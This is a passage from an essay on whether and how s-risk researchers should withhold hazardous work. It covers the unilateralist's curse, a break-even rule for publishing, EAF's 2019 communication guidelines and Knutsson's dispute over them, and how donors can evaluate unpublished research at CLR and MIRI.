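Majority voting does well because at least three of the five must make the same mistake. It also performs well in Bostrom and colleagues' own model. But to hold a real vote, the author has to show the draft to the voters, and that may be the disclosure in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an author who cannot consult anyone could imagine the vote instead, and publish only if most of the people able to publish would probably approve.

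They also suggest a method that needs no vote, in which a group asks what it would believe if it knew that every other group had looked at the same question and decided against publishing. This should make the group more cautious, just as similar reasoning leads a careful bidder in an auction to bid less. In one version of the model, with standard assumptions about the errors, a group acting alone should publish whenever its estimate of the value of publishing is above zero. With two groups, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to the original model, argues that the curse mainly affects people who fail to allow for their own position.

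History supports restraint less clearly than the model does. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that it is not clear their proposed rule would have improved matters in past cases. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, and most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They add that deference to authority may have held people back so much in the past that the curse was a useful counterweight.

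Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would make things worse in a group already biased against acting alone. This weakens the case for adding more caution in s-risk research, where CLR already treats publicity about s-risks as potentially harmful and the 2019 guidelines encourage writers to consider holding some material back. A researcher surrounded by cautious colleagues may be more likely to suppress something useful than to release something dangerous.

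### A break-even rule for publication

The curse explains why a group should distrust its own estimate, but the group still needs a way of making one. The simplest rule is to publish if the benefit exceeds the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm:

publish if B > p × H

Here p is the probability that publication causes the harm, no longer the chance that a group makes a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a paper would bring a benefit of 10 units and risk a harm of 1,000 units. The break-even value of p is 10 divided by 1,000, or 1%. If the group thinks p is 0.5%, the expected harm is 5 units and the group should publish. If it thinks p is 2%, the expected harm is 20 units and the group should not publish.

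When an idea is already public, the group should count only what its own paper would add. Some of the harm may happen anyway, and readers can already get some of the benefit elsewhere. If p₀ is the probability of harm without the paper and p₁ the probability with it, the rule becomes

publish if added B > (p₁ − p₀) × H

Vollmer and colleagues recommend much the same comparison in their checklist. They ask authors whether a publication's added benefit is worth its added risk, especially when existing work already makes similar points. The numbers in this table are again illustrative.

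| Draft | Added benefit | Added probability of harm | Expected harm, if H = 1,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New idea, lower risk | 10 | 0.5% | 5 | Publish |
| New idea, higher risk | 10 | 2% | 20 | Withhold |
| Repeats a public idea | 1 | 0.2% | 2 | Withhold |
| Adds a defense to a public idea | 6 | 0.2% | 2 | Publish |

Whether an idea is already public does not settle whether to publish more about it. Repeating the idea may add little risk but even less benefit, while a paper that adds a defense may be worth publishing even though it draws attention to the danger. Publishing a good enough defense may even make harm less likely, in which case safety and openness do not conflict.

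The rule compares only publishing and withholding, but private circulation may be better than either. In the first row of the table, full publication has an expected net value of 5 units. If sending the draft to selected safety researchers produced 7 units of benefit and carried a 0.1% risk, its expected net value would be 6 units. The case for private circulation is strongest when only a few people could act on the work and the author knows who they are. It is weaker when nobody knows who might spot an error or find a use for the idea.

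Groups can easily overestimate the benefit of publishing. Outside criticism is one of the main things an author hopes to gain, but a published paper may not get much of it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten AI alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot that Navaie coded alone, but it gives slight support to the case for withholding, since a withheld paper might not have received outside scrutiny even if it had been published.

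But the calculation should also include a harm that can't be seen in any single draft. Bostrom thought that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness was what he called norm hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions would weaken the habits of truth-seeking and honest reporting. Withholding one paper may do very little harm, but if a whole field gets used to withholding papers, its members may become worse at noticing when they are wrong.

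### Irreversibility and delay

A group that withholds research can still publish it later, but it can't reliably undo publication. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is more serious when an action is irreversible. They give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and a hugely powerful explosion. He vowed at first to tell nobody, but when war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but the work continued without him.

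Because publication can't be undone, waiting can be better even when a paper passes the break-even test. Suppose a draft has an even chance of being worth 10 units or −8 units. Its expected value is 1 unit, so it passes. But if a year of careful review would show which value is correct, the group could wait and publish only if the draft turned out to be good, for an expected value of 5 units. Waiting would then be worth 4 units more than publishing now, minus any value lost through the delay.

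The argument for delaying publication works only if the group learns something during the delay. A draft is no safer to publish after a year if it has no reviewer and no date for a new decision. Navaie proposes a formal procedure for judging claims that research is hazardous, along with four levels of disclosure that would let a group release part of its work. A group could use the delay to carry out a procedure like this.

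Delay can also be irreversible if, as DiGiovanni warns, a powerful AI system may soon lock in its goals. A paper on how to stop AI systems from making catastrophic threats would lose most of its value if it came out after developers had settled how those systems bargain. Authors also leave and forget what they knew. Rotblat correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, so his silence could not have kept the idea secret for long. Waiting therefore makes the most sense when nobody else is close to finding the result and it would not help with an urgent decision.

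### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The break-even rule is hard to apply when the possible harm is as large as an s-risk. Suppose the harm is a trillion units and the benefit of a paper is still 10. The group should then withhold the paper if its chance of causing the harm is greater than one in 100 billion, but nobody can estimate a probability that precisely. A guess of one in ten billion gives an expected harm of 100 units, so the group would withhold the paper, while a guess of one in a trillion gives 1 unit, so the group would publish it. No experience could show which guess was better.

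A cautious researcher can always imagine a way for a paper to contribute to a disaster. If that were enough reason to withhold it, almost any publication about s-risks would be too dangerous, even a general introduction or a fundraising appeal. Both 80,000 Hours and DiGiovanni believe the worst s-risks are improbable, but that would not weaken this reasoning much. Bostrom argued that risks to humanity's whole future can deserve substantial concern even if they are very unlikely and very remote, because so much is at stake.

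However, the same reasoning applies to the benefits of publishing, and counting only the harms makes withholding look safer than it is. A withheld paper might have contained an idea that would have prevented an s-risk, or an outside reader might have found a mistake that was leading the field in a dangerous direction. If a paper has a one-in-ten-billion chance of causing a vast harm and an equal chance of preventing one of the same size, the expected effects cancel out. The decision then depends on which probability is slightly larger, and nobody knows that.

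A more workable approach is to give a hazard little weight until someone can describe how it would arise. The author would have to identify what kind of reader might misuse the work, explain what that reader would learn that they could not easily find elsewhere, and give some reason to think defenders would gain less. This standard would sometimes let real dangers through, because people do not foresee every misuse, but it can distinguish between drafts, which the bare calculation cannot do. A new and specific method for making threats more effective would be a strong candidate for withholding. Withholding a general explanation of why such threats are dangerous would be much harder to justify, since the basic idea is easy to find and people who might prevent the harm need to understand it.

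## The 2019 communication guidelines and the dispute over them

The best-documented dispute about communication in this field is more about framing than withholding. In March 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), then the parent of the group that became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), drafted guidelines asking writers to say less about how bad the future might be. In return, Nick Beckstead of the funder Open Philanthropy wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), which asked other longtermist writers to say more about the danger of future suffering. Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million in July, the month Beckstead last updated his document. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked for EAF's research arm, publicly criticized the arrangement in October, and EAF released both documents in December.

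### Why two groups wrote guidelines

Until 2018, longtermists who worked on s-risks had little contact with those who worked mainly on human extinction. In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote that its research had received less attention as a result, even though both groups were concerned about AI. EAF spent about four years trying to bring the groups closer together. It asked people in the other group for feedback, and in response it advocated its moral views less in public and did more research on reducing s-risks.

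The two groups had some reason to be wary of each other. People who expect the future to hold an enormous amount of happiness will see extinction as the loss of nearly everything of value, while those who give strong priority to preventing suffering may think an empty future would be better than a populated one. EAF rejected violence in pursuit of an empty future, but a stranger who read about astronomical suffering could still conclude that such a future would be better.

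According to Vollmer and colleagues, who wrote EAF's guidelines, Beckstead wrote his in response to theirs. EAF sent out the two documents together, and each links to the other. Both circulated privately, so anyone who wanted to pass one on had to ask permission first. Beckstead described his as something to share with individuals where useful, but "not intended for publication".

Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute endorsed Beckstead's document. Nick Bostrom, Will MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman, four well-known writers on the long-term future, endorsed it individually. EAF listed no endorsers for its own guidelines and said it did not presume to speak for everyone with suffering-focused views.

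### What EAF asked writers to do

EAF's stated reason was fear of inspiring violence. Vollmer and colleagues worried that someone might decide to bring about human extinction if they held three beliefs at once: the future will probably contain more bad than good; a person should always do whatever seems best from their own narrow perspective, even against common-sense rules and most other people's values; and a person should take their explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

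Vollmer and colleagues knew of no specific case of such aggression. They thought any attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and would probably increase suffering. They also expected EAF to lose donors and recruits, and AI alignment researchers to stop working with it.

EAF already argued against acting alone on a narrow calculation, and it did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which it regarded as a core part of effective altruism. It instead asked writers to do less to advocate pessimism about the future.

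This step is the hardest to defend, because a pessimistic forecast might be correct and a careful author would be playing it down over what a few readers with other, mistaken beliefs might do. The forecast is also partly a moral judgment. Vollmer and colleagues noted that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect the future to be very positive on empirical grounds. But someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness could accept that prediction and still judge the future bad overall. If EAF asks such a person not to say so, it asks them to leave out one of the main implications of their ethics.

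The guidelines covered all public communication, including personal blogs, talks and scholarly publications. Their main advice was to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. EAF considered a text particularly risky if it presented efforts to increase the risk of extinction as praiseworthy, drew attention to the option of destroying the world, or suggested ways of doing it. It advised authors to reconsider publishing a text if such an idea was central to it. If readers might only infer the idea, authors should look for ways to make that less likely. EAF also suggested circulating texts privately, and said it had raised awareness of s-risks this way.

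Writers who still wanted to discuss more fundamental questions were to "go beyond academic norms" in presenting the best arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, mention how widely effective altruists accepted those arguments. EAF suggested works to cite, including Beckstead's doctoral dissertation on the importance of the far future, an essay by Shulman, and writing on moral uncertainty by Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. It left the final choice to the writer and noted that some of the suggestions might not suit an academic text.

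EAF said it was not asking anyone to lie or distort their views, and that honesty should come first if a writer could not reconcile it with cooperation. This protected writers from having to endorse something they did not believe, but it gave readers much less protection, because a writer can leave out a sincere belief without stating anything false.

EAF also wanted writers to acknowledge other ways of improving the long-term future, such as preventing extinction, and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. It planned to redefine s-risks by the end of 2019 to focus on the scenarios with the worst expected outcomes. It asked anyone planning to write on the subject to get in touch first.

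#### The checklist

EAF condensed its advice into a short checklist. Before starting, an author was to consider three things:

- whether a piece on practical ways to reduce s-risks would have most of the same benefits without drawing attention to how negative the future could be
- whether the added benefit of a new publication justified the added risk, given what was already available
- whether to write it as an adversarial collaboration, meaning together with someone who disagrees

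The guidelines asked writers to imagine their least sophisticated reader before publishing, and to consider whether that reader might come away more pessimistic than the writer or thinking that it could be right to make extinction more likely. They also asked writers to check that the text treated opposing views charitably and to consider asking people with different views for comments. Vollmer and Lukas Gloor, another of the guidelines' four authors, offered to read drafts.

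The checklist is the closest thing to a publication review that EAF or CLR has made public, but authors applied it themselves. It gave nobody the power to approve or block a draft, and consulting Vollmer or Gloor was optional. It dealt mainly with extremist readers. Apart from the general comparison of risks and benefits, it had no question about whether a draft could help someone make threats, although that is a more obvious danger of CLR's research on conflict between AI systems.

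### What Beckstead asked in return

Beckstead wrote mainly for effective altruist organizations that publish on longtermism and existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He asked them to acknowledge that the future might turn out badly even if humanity survives, and might contain significant suffering. His examples of possible causes included a single world power with bad principles and conflict between advanced AI systems. He also asked them not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, or that a surviving civilization is bound to do well, unless they were deliberately arguing for that.

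He also asked writers to point out assumptions that people with suffering-focused views might reject, such as that it is very valuable for many flourishing future generations to exist, or that future lives will be good on average.

EAF cared most about the request that writers mention, where appropriate, ideas for reducing astronomical suffering, such as approaches to AI alignment designed to limit harm. Beckstead put the request in bold for that reason, but limited it to writers who felt comfortable raising these ideas and found doing so plausibly helpful, and to audiences open to unusual ideas. Writers also had to follow EAF's guidelines when they raised them.

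Beckstead suggested that people writing major works on longtermism ask someone familiar with s-risks, such as Vollmer or Gloor, for feedback. He also recommended mentioning ideas that discourage extremism, including moral uncertainty and the unilateralist's curse. Both documents condemned violence in almost the same words and asked readers to report anyone who advocated it.

Like EAF, Beckstead put truth before cooperation, but he was more specific about what that ruled out. He told writers not to overstate how plausible they found an idea, cite work that did not deserve it, or support proposals they thought unpromising. EAF's guidelines have no comparable list, although their readers were under more pressure to cite particular works.

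EAF was already getting something in return by July. In a message that Knutsson later published, Stefan Torges, one of EAF's co-executive directors, wrote that EAF had been able to comment on important content by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Beckstead had also invited several people to EAF's research retreat in May. Torges acknowledged that in exchange "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent".

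### The $1 million grant

Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, dates the grant to July 2019. The grant was for two years of research and general operations. If EAF spread it evenly over the two years, it would have covered about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000.

Beckstead and his colleague Claire Zabel investigated the grant. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy said it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work so far, although it thought some of its projects were clearly good. Open Philanthropy shared the aim of preventing suffering but believed such speculative work needed careful communication and "could be counterproductive otherwise". A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on objectives that people with different values share.

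Vollmer and colleagues also listed better access to large donors among the benefits they expected from cooperation. In its plans for 2020, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example.

The guidelines and the grant were connected, as EAF said publicly. It is less clear whether the guidelines were a condition of the grant. Open Philanthropy may have told EAF that it would get the money only if it wrote and distributed them. Or EAF may have changed its approach for its own reasons, and a hesitant funder then felt able to support it. The first draft of the guidelines came about four months before the grant, which fits either explanation, since discussions about a large grant can easily take that long.

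### Knutsson's objections

Knutsson published the essay *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them* on 16 October 2019. He had been a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), EAF's research arm, and was by then a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University. Torges had sent him both sets of guidelines on 18 July. Knutsson criticized them to their authors, and on 29 July he proposed that FRI remove him from its website, which it did.

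Knutsson mainly objected that a funder and its grantee had coordinated in private to influence which moral ideas people defended in public. Readers of an article would not know that its author had agreed to play down pessimism or had added certain references at EAF's suggestion. He thought this went against the scientific ideal that researchers should freely pursue ideas and test them against each other. He also pointed out that several of the suggested works were by Beckstead or by people who had endorsed his document.

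Knutsson did not think a university employee should endorse such guidelines. At least one academic institution also seems to have had doubts, since Torges compared Knutsson's reluctance to "GPI's reservations". "GPI" presumably refers to the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which is not among the endorsers.

#### Pressure on academic work

The most concrete incident concerned Knutsson's paper *The World Destruction Argument*. Negative utilitarianism is the view that reducing suffering is all or nearly all that matters morally. Critics object that it would favor destroying the world, because that would end all suffering. Knutsson replied that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it would favor killing everyone and replacing them with other beings if this produced the greatest total well-being.

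On 26 July, shortly after a journal accepted the paper, Torges wrote to Knutsson to ask whether he had considered changing the title or abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter. Knutsson had not found it especially problematic when someone else suggested a change after acceptance. He objected to Torges's question because EAF had just reached an understanding with Beckstead, whose moral views the paper challenged. The September version of EAF's guidelines links to the paper, apparently as an example of writing that draws attention to the option of destroying the world.

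Knutsson described two further incidents. In September a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, quoted Knutsson's paper in a post about thought experiments in which beings replace humanity. Vollmer had talked to the member shortly before and told Knutsson that he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. In the other, Torges contacted a philosophy professor who was giving a seminar defending the view that extinction could be good overall. Knutsson did not know what Torges said, but he thought a simple warning about how extremists might react would have been fine.

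By Knutsson's own account, EAF did not stop anyone from publishing in any of these cases. Torges asked a question and accepted the answer, and the forum post appeared. But EAF also funded researchers, and Knutsson wrote that someone had told him, in effect, that he could probably get future funding if he followed the guidelines. A researcher who needed the money more might have changed the title without anyone else finding out.

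#### The argument about motives

Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Several people behind the guidelines had promoted or expressed sympathy for utilitarian ideas, and philosophers have long objected that utilitarianism can justify killing innocent people. He argued that if the people behind the guidelines were so worried about ethical theories leading to murder, they should have worried about their own. He suspected they also wanted to spread their own moral views at the expense of competing ones.

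The argument is stronger as a complaint about unequal treatment than as evidence of a hidden motive. Beckstead warned his readers that naive forms of consequentialism could cause real harm, and he asked them to counter such thinking. But he did not ask anyone to talk less about the enormous value of the future in case a fanatic acted on it, whereas EAF asked pessimists for much the same restraint about their own views. A defender of the guidelines could reply that a reader who thinks the future is bad has a more direct motive for causing extinction, which would be worse than any ordinary killing.

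Knutsson wrote that he did not attribute malicious intentions to anyone at EAF or FRI, and he described Torges as a nice person who wanted to help those who suffer. He admitted that he did not have conclusive evidence for everything in the essay and presented some of it as grounds for further investigation.

### Evidence and inference

Parts of Knutsson's account rest on now-public documents or on messages he quoted. Other parts are his recollections of conversations or his guesses about people's reasons.

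| Question | Documents and quoted messages | Knutsson's recollection or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Did EAF discourage pessimistic claims about the future? | Yes, in the September guidelines and in Torges's message of 18 July | The July version may have used stronger wording |
| Did people have to follow the guidelines? | EAF "encouraged" writers to follow them | Torges gave him to understand that they were binding on anyone EAF employed or funded |
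| Did Beckstead influence EAF's guidelines? | EAF said it worked with him to develop the two documents | He gathered from a conversation that Beckstead was involved in the part about pessimism |
| Was the grant conditional on them? | Open Philanthropy wanted careful communication, and neither organization published any such condition | He gathered from an EAF manager that the grant might not have happened without them |
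| Why did Torges ask about the paper's title? | The paper fits EAF's description of risky content | Torges was acting on what Beckstead would have wanted |

Knutsson lost access to the version of EAF's guidelines that Torges showed him in July, and EAF refused to give him a copy. He had only the version of 10 September, which he believed EAF had revised after his criticism. The July version matters more for his argument because it was in circulation around the time of the grant. If it was much stricter, the September version makes what EAF had agreed to look milder than it was. If the changes were small, EAF could have shown this by releasing the July version.

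### The unanswered questions

After publishing the essay, Knutsson (2019) wrote to Open Philanthropy on 31 October and asked whether the grant had depended, explicitly or implicitly, on EAF writing or distributing guidelines. He also asked whether Beckstead had influenced EAF's text and, if so, whether he had done so as part of his job. A communications officer replied that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson then asked more directly whether Open Philanthropy had ever encouraged a grantee not to write favorably about the idea that the future will be bad, and received the same answer.

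EAF was no more forthcoming. Knutsson (2019) sent Torges similar questions on 2 November, including whether anyone outside EAF had helped choose the suggested references and whether the July version had included an instruction for writers to "strongly consider" them. Torges replied that he could not share further information. Knutsson sent a shorter second message, and Torges answered that EAF was not interested in engaging with him on the issue. Knutsson summarized these replies instead of quoting them because neither organization had said whether he could publish them. He wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had received no answer by the end of the month.

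The refusals are weak evidence of a hidden condition. Organizations often decline to talk to someone who has just accused them of wrongdoing, and Knutsson had not asked them these questions before publishing. Still, Open Philanthropy described openness as one of its core values, and EAF said it strove for full transparency. Either could have briefly said that the grant had no such condition, if that was true.

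Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum had little sympathy for the essay. In a discussion there, *problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford called it petty and overdramatic. He thought guidelines against encouraging people to end the world were very reasonable. He also criticized Knutsson for barely trying to verify his claims and for not giving the people he accused a chance to reply. One commenter objected to the publication of confidential correspondence, and another thought a shorter, better researched piece on the same themes could have been valuable.

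In reply to the complaint about procedure, Knutsson said he did not expect honest answers from many of the people involved, feared for his safety and lacked the time for a full investigation. This explains his choice, but readers still got only one side of the story. Hurford's defense of the guidelines covered only part of them. Few people would object to a rule against encouraging mass murder, but EAF had also asked writers to say less about whether the future will be bad, even though most people who believe it will be are not going to attack anyone.

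### EAF's public answer

In December 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) described the two documents in its plans for 2020 as a cooperative effort that would benefit both groups. It expected more outside experts to contribute to its research and expected popular writing on effective altruism to represent s-risks better. It gave the 80,000 Hours job board and earlier edits to an introductory article as examples. EAF also felt responsible for making sure that people who came to prioritize s-risks through its writing shared its commitment against violence.

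EAF listed its handling of the guidelines among its mistakes for the year. It thought it should have sought feedback more systematically, and some people in its network were unhappy with the result. It had planned to describe the project in its end-of-year update but now believed it should have taken the time to publish the full guidelines sooner. EAF said it was making them public because some community members had suggested it.

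In the comments, an EAF staff member added that community feedback had been largely positive and most people were in favor. This is probably true of the people EAF asked, but EAF acknowledged that it had not asked systematically. The people it knew best may also have been the most likely to approve. EAF did not publish any figures or say how many of the people it consulted were academics, who had the strongest professional reasons to object.

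In its account, EAF did not answer Knutsson's main questions. It did not say whether Open Philanthropy had asked for the guidelines, what Beckstead had contributed to EAF's text, or what had changed between July and September.

### Whether the trade was lopsided

The most useful discussion of the arrangement took place in the comments under the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans. One reader had thought the foundation was making a fairly one-sided compromise in return for grants. After learning about Beckstead's guidelines, the reader considered it a much better deal, but on reflection still found it somewhat unequal, because almost everyone regards astronomical suffering as terrible and classical utilitarians therefore give up little by mentioning it. People with suffering-focused views had to emphasize moral uncertainty, cite arguments against their own position and soften their objections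 to the opposing one.

The reader asked whether Beckstead's document mentioned any specific suffering-focused views, such as the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is a moral reason not to create a miserable life but no comparable reason to create a happy one. The reader thought EAF's guidelines might help s-risk research as a whole but could be a net loss for anyone who considered it important to promote suffering-focused ethics.

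The EAF staff member replied that both documents asked writers to represent their own views honestly, mention moral uncertainty and include arguments that mattered to the other group. The staff member added that balanced arguments would be more convincing to other effective altruists. EAF's recent workshops and requests for comments on drafts had drawn much more engagement than its earlier writing on suffering-focused ethics, the staff member said, but they were less sure this approach would work better outside the movement. EAF would reassess the guidelines after a year and could drop them if they worked badly.

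By then EAF had posted both documents, and the reader partly conceded. Beckstead was asking people to discuss practical concerns they might not otherwise have had, for example because they expected happiness to far outweigh any suffering. This was a different kind of concession from EAF's, but the reader could see how it might be fair.

The texts partly support both sides. Beckstead did not name the procreation asymmetry or negative utilitarianism, but he asked writers to point out when they were assuming that it is good for many happy people to exist in future, an assumption that defenders of the asymmetry reject. He also recommended an essay on value systems that prioritize avoiding bad outcomes. An optimist could follow all of his advice and still say everything they believed about the future, while a pessimist who followed EAF's advice would usually leave out some of what they believed.

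The guidelines also benefited some of the people asked to follow them more than others. EAF gained influence over widely read publications and better relations with funders and AI researchers. An independent academic such as Knutsson gained little from this, yet EAF asked him to follow the same guidelines and said that the other side's cooperation depended partly on writers like him. The trade may well have been good for s-risk research but bad for some of the people who had to show restraint.

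The reader then asked about two difficult cases. The staff member thought it seemed fine under the guidelines to argue that people should work on other problems instead of extinction risks. Advocating voluntary human extinction might inspire riskier writing, the staff member said, and the answer there depended a great deal on the framing and context. The staff member did not have time to go into detail in public but offered to discuss it privately. An author with a borderline draft would also have had to ask privately, because the written guidelines did not settle such cases.

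The reader also suggested splitting the work between two organizations, one focused on s-risks and the other openly promoting suffering-focused views. The Center for Reducing Suffering has since taken on something like the second role.

### The guidelines after 2019

EAF had promised to reassess the guidelines' benefits and drawbacks at the end of 2020. By then it had become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which planned the evaluation for 2021 instead. CLR was still uncertain how to spread its research and wanted to review several past decisions that had shaped its approach, including the guidelines.

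The full evaluation did not take place in 2021 either. After talking to Open Philanthropy staff, CLR extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It said it had been unable to put as much work into the project as it would have liked, and that it planned a more thorough effort for 2022. CLR was evidently still treating the guidelines as an understanding with Open Philanthropy more than two years after the grant.

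The Center on Long-Term Risk's review of 2022 does not mention the guidelines. It contains no results from the planned evaluation and no decision about whether the commitment would continue into 2023. CLR was short of money and operations staff that year, so the evaluation may have been another task it did not finish. CLR said it was still careful in how it communicated about s-risks but did not attribute this to the guidelines.

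It is hard to tell how much the guidelines changed what people wrote. CLR has mostly published practical and technical research since 2019, as the guidelines recommended, but EAF had begun to move away from moral advocacy before it wrote them. The effect on independent writers is even harder to judge, because a writer who dropped a pessimistic argument after reading the guidelines would have had little reason to say so.

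## Whether outsiders can judge unpublished research

When a group does not publish its research, outsiders cannot correct its mistakes, donors cannot tell good secret work from no work at all, and other researchers cannot build on the results. Critics of secrecy often raise these problems together, but they need different remedies. To catch mistakes, a group needs a few competent readers willing to say when an argument fails. Donors need someone trustworthy to confirm that the work exists and is good, but they do not have to read it themselves. Other researchers need the work itself. Sharing drafts privately can catch many mistakes, but it does little for researchers the group has never heard of, and one of them may be the person who could do most with the work.

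### The donor's dilemma

A reviewer writing under the name Larks published an annual survey of AI safety organizations for donors, the last of which covered 2021. Larks compared each group's research with its budget, relying mainly on public information. The 2018 survey described a dilemma for donors over secret research. If they fund any group that calls its work important but secret, they will end up supporting some charlatans, or people doing very little. But refusing to fund secret work penalizes researchers who have good reasons for withholding it, and gives them a financial motive to release something dangerous.

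Larks was writing about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mathematical research on AI safety. In November 2018, MIRI had announced that it would keep most of its results internal by default. Larks accepted that this might be necessary, but pointed out that a group might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something wrong.

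Larks considered several ways donors could deal with secret research. They could trust researchers of exceptional integrity, if they could identify such people, but Larks did not think MIRI met that standard and added that few other organizations did. Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones, although they would be less credible if they were close to the researchers. Larks did not know of any large donor who was doing this. Donors could also hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing but not dangerous results.

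Larks had donated to MIRI for many years but gave it nothing that year, mainly because of its lack of disclosure, and chose two organizations that had published more. MIRI's large budget and reserves also counted against it. Larks published the decision in a simple letter cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. This is only one donor, but it shows that a group can lose funding over secrecy even when a sympathetic reviewer thinks the secrecy may be justified.

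Secrecy also has drawbacks for a field. Larks feared that AI safety would look unproductive to potential recruits if researchers hid their best work. Larks also knew of a result that MIRI decided not to publish in 2010 and had never released, and suspected it might since have been forgotten.

A group can give a reviewer some evidence about its work without publishing everything. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute showed Larks abstracts of papers in progress, which Larks found promising. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects, funded a doctoral student without naming them, but it described the grant's purpose and brought in an additional outside reviewer. Larks was fairly confident the grant was good but thought the anonymity made it harder for donors to oversee the fund.

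### Larks's reviews of the Center on Long-Term Risk

Larks reviewed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) or its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), every year from 2018 to 2021. The reviews discuss published papers, finances and moral outlook but do not mention unpublished research.

A reviewer evidently does not have to share a group's priorities to assess its work. Larks disliked this group's ethics but found several of its papers interesting or useful. In the 2018 entry, Larks associated the group with negative utilitarianism and called that view absurd and potentially dangerous, but was somewhat reassured by the group's research on cooperating with people who hold other values. In later entries, Larks called suffering-focused ethics misguided but said that the group approached it thoughtfully.

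The entry for 2019 shows how much a donor could miss by looking only at publications. Larks found no paper directly relevant to AI alignment with an FRI researcher as lead author, compared with four the year before, and put the spending of FRI's parent organization at $1,125,000. But the group also held three workshops and circulated its internal drafts that year. CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* says the group published a research agenda on conflict between AI systems at the end of 2019, which was probably too late for Larks to include it.

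Larks also raised objections that required reading the papers. In one paper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements for people who delegate a negotiation to agents. Larks observed that the method seemed to require the people delegating to be very competent, and asked why they would then need agents. There may be a good answer, and anyone working on the theory can now see the question and try to answer it.

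Publication helps donors only if someone reads the work on their behalf. In July 2023, Eevee asked in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* why nobody did for longtermist groups what GiveWell does for global health charities. Larks, who had written such reviews, replied that they had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work and that it was never clear how many people they helped, although some donors had said they found them useful, sometimes years later. In the same discussion, Ozzie Gooen thought there was little demand for an evaluator because a few large funders supplied most of the money. He also thought that people in the field were on friendly terms and that candid evaluation was scarce. If he was right, small donors might still not get an independent assessment even if CLR published everything.

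### The evaluation that CLR planned

CLR's staff have acknowledged much of the problem. In their review of 2021, they wrote that unpublished research made it difficult to give a coherent public account of their progress. They also wrote that they had no systematic evaluation of their research, especially by external peers, and called this "not ideal".

At the end of 2020, the only systematic evaluation of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) work was its own annual review, for which staff answered deliberately vague questions about performance. CLR planned to ask outside experts about the quality and impact of its work, and was considering surveys, interviews and in-depth assessments of particular pieces of research. A year later, staff reported that they had not had the capacity to do this, and that evaluation was hard in any case because CLR's priorities were so unusual.

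That second reason explains only part of the difficulty. Few outsiders could say whether conflict between AI systems deserves more attention than other sources of s-risk, but many game theorists could check whether a model of such a conflict supports the conclusions CLR draws from it.

CLR evaluated its events quite carefully. It asked participants in its two introductory seminars in 2021 whether they would recommend the seminars, and the average scores were 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5. For research, the main part of its work, CLR gave donors an assessment written by senior staff.

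The evaluation planned in 2020 does not appear in the 2022 review either. Besides journal submissions and comments on drafts, the Center on Long-Term Risk offered donors testimonials from people who knew its work well. Some of them may have read unpublished research, but a charity chooses which testimonials to print and has no reason to include an unfavorable one.

### Private readers as a substitute for public review

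Defenders of selective disclosure can reply that CLR's unpublished work gets outside scrutiny. Researchers discuss it at workshops and comment on drafts, referees examine the papers on less sensitive subjects, and donors can judge the group by its record. The value of each kind of scrutiny depends on who chooses the readers, whether they can publish their objections, and whether they see the withheld work.

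| Form of scrutiny | Who chooses the readers | Can they object in public? | Do they see withheld work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | CLR | CLR's reviews do not say | Yes, whatever CLR circulates |
| Comments on drafts | Mostly CLR | CLR's reviews do not say | Yes, one draft at a time |
| Journals and conferences | Editors and organizers | Yes, once the paper is out | No |
| Track record | Nobody, since anyone can look | Yes | Only work that CLR later releases |

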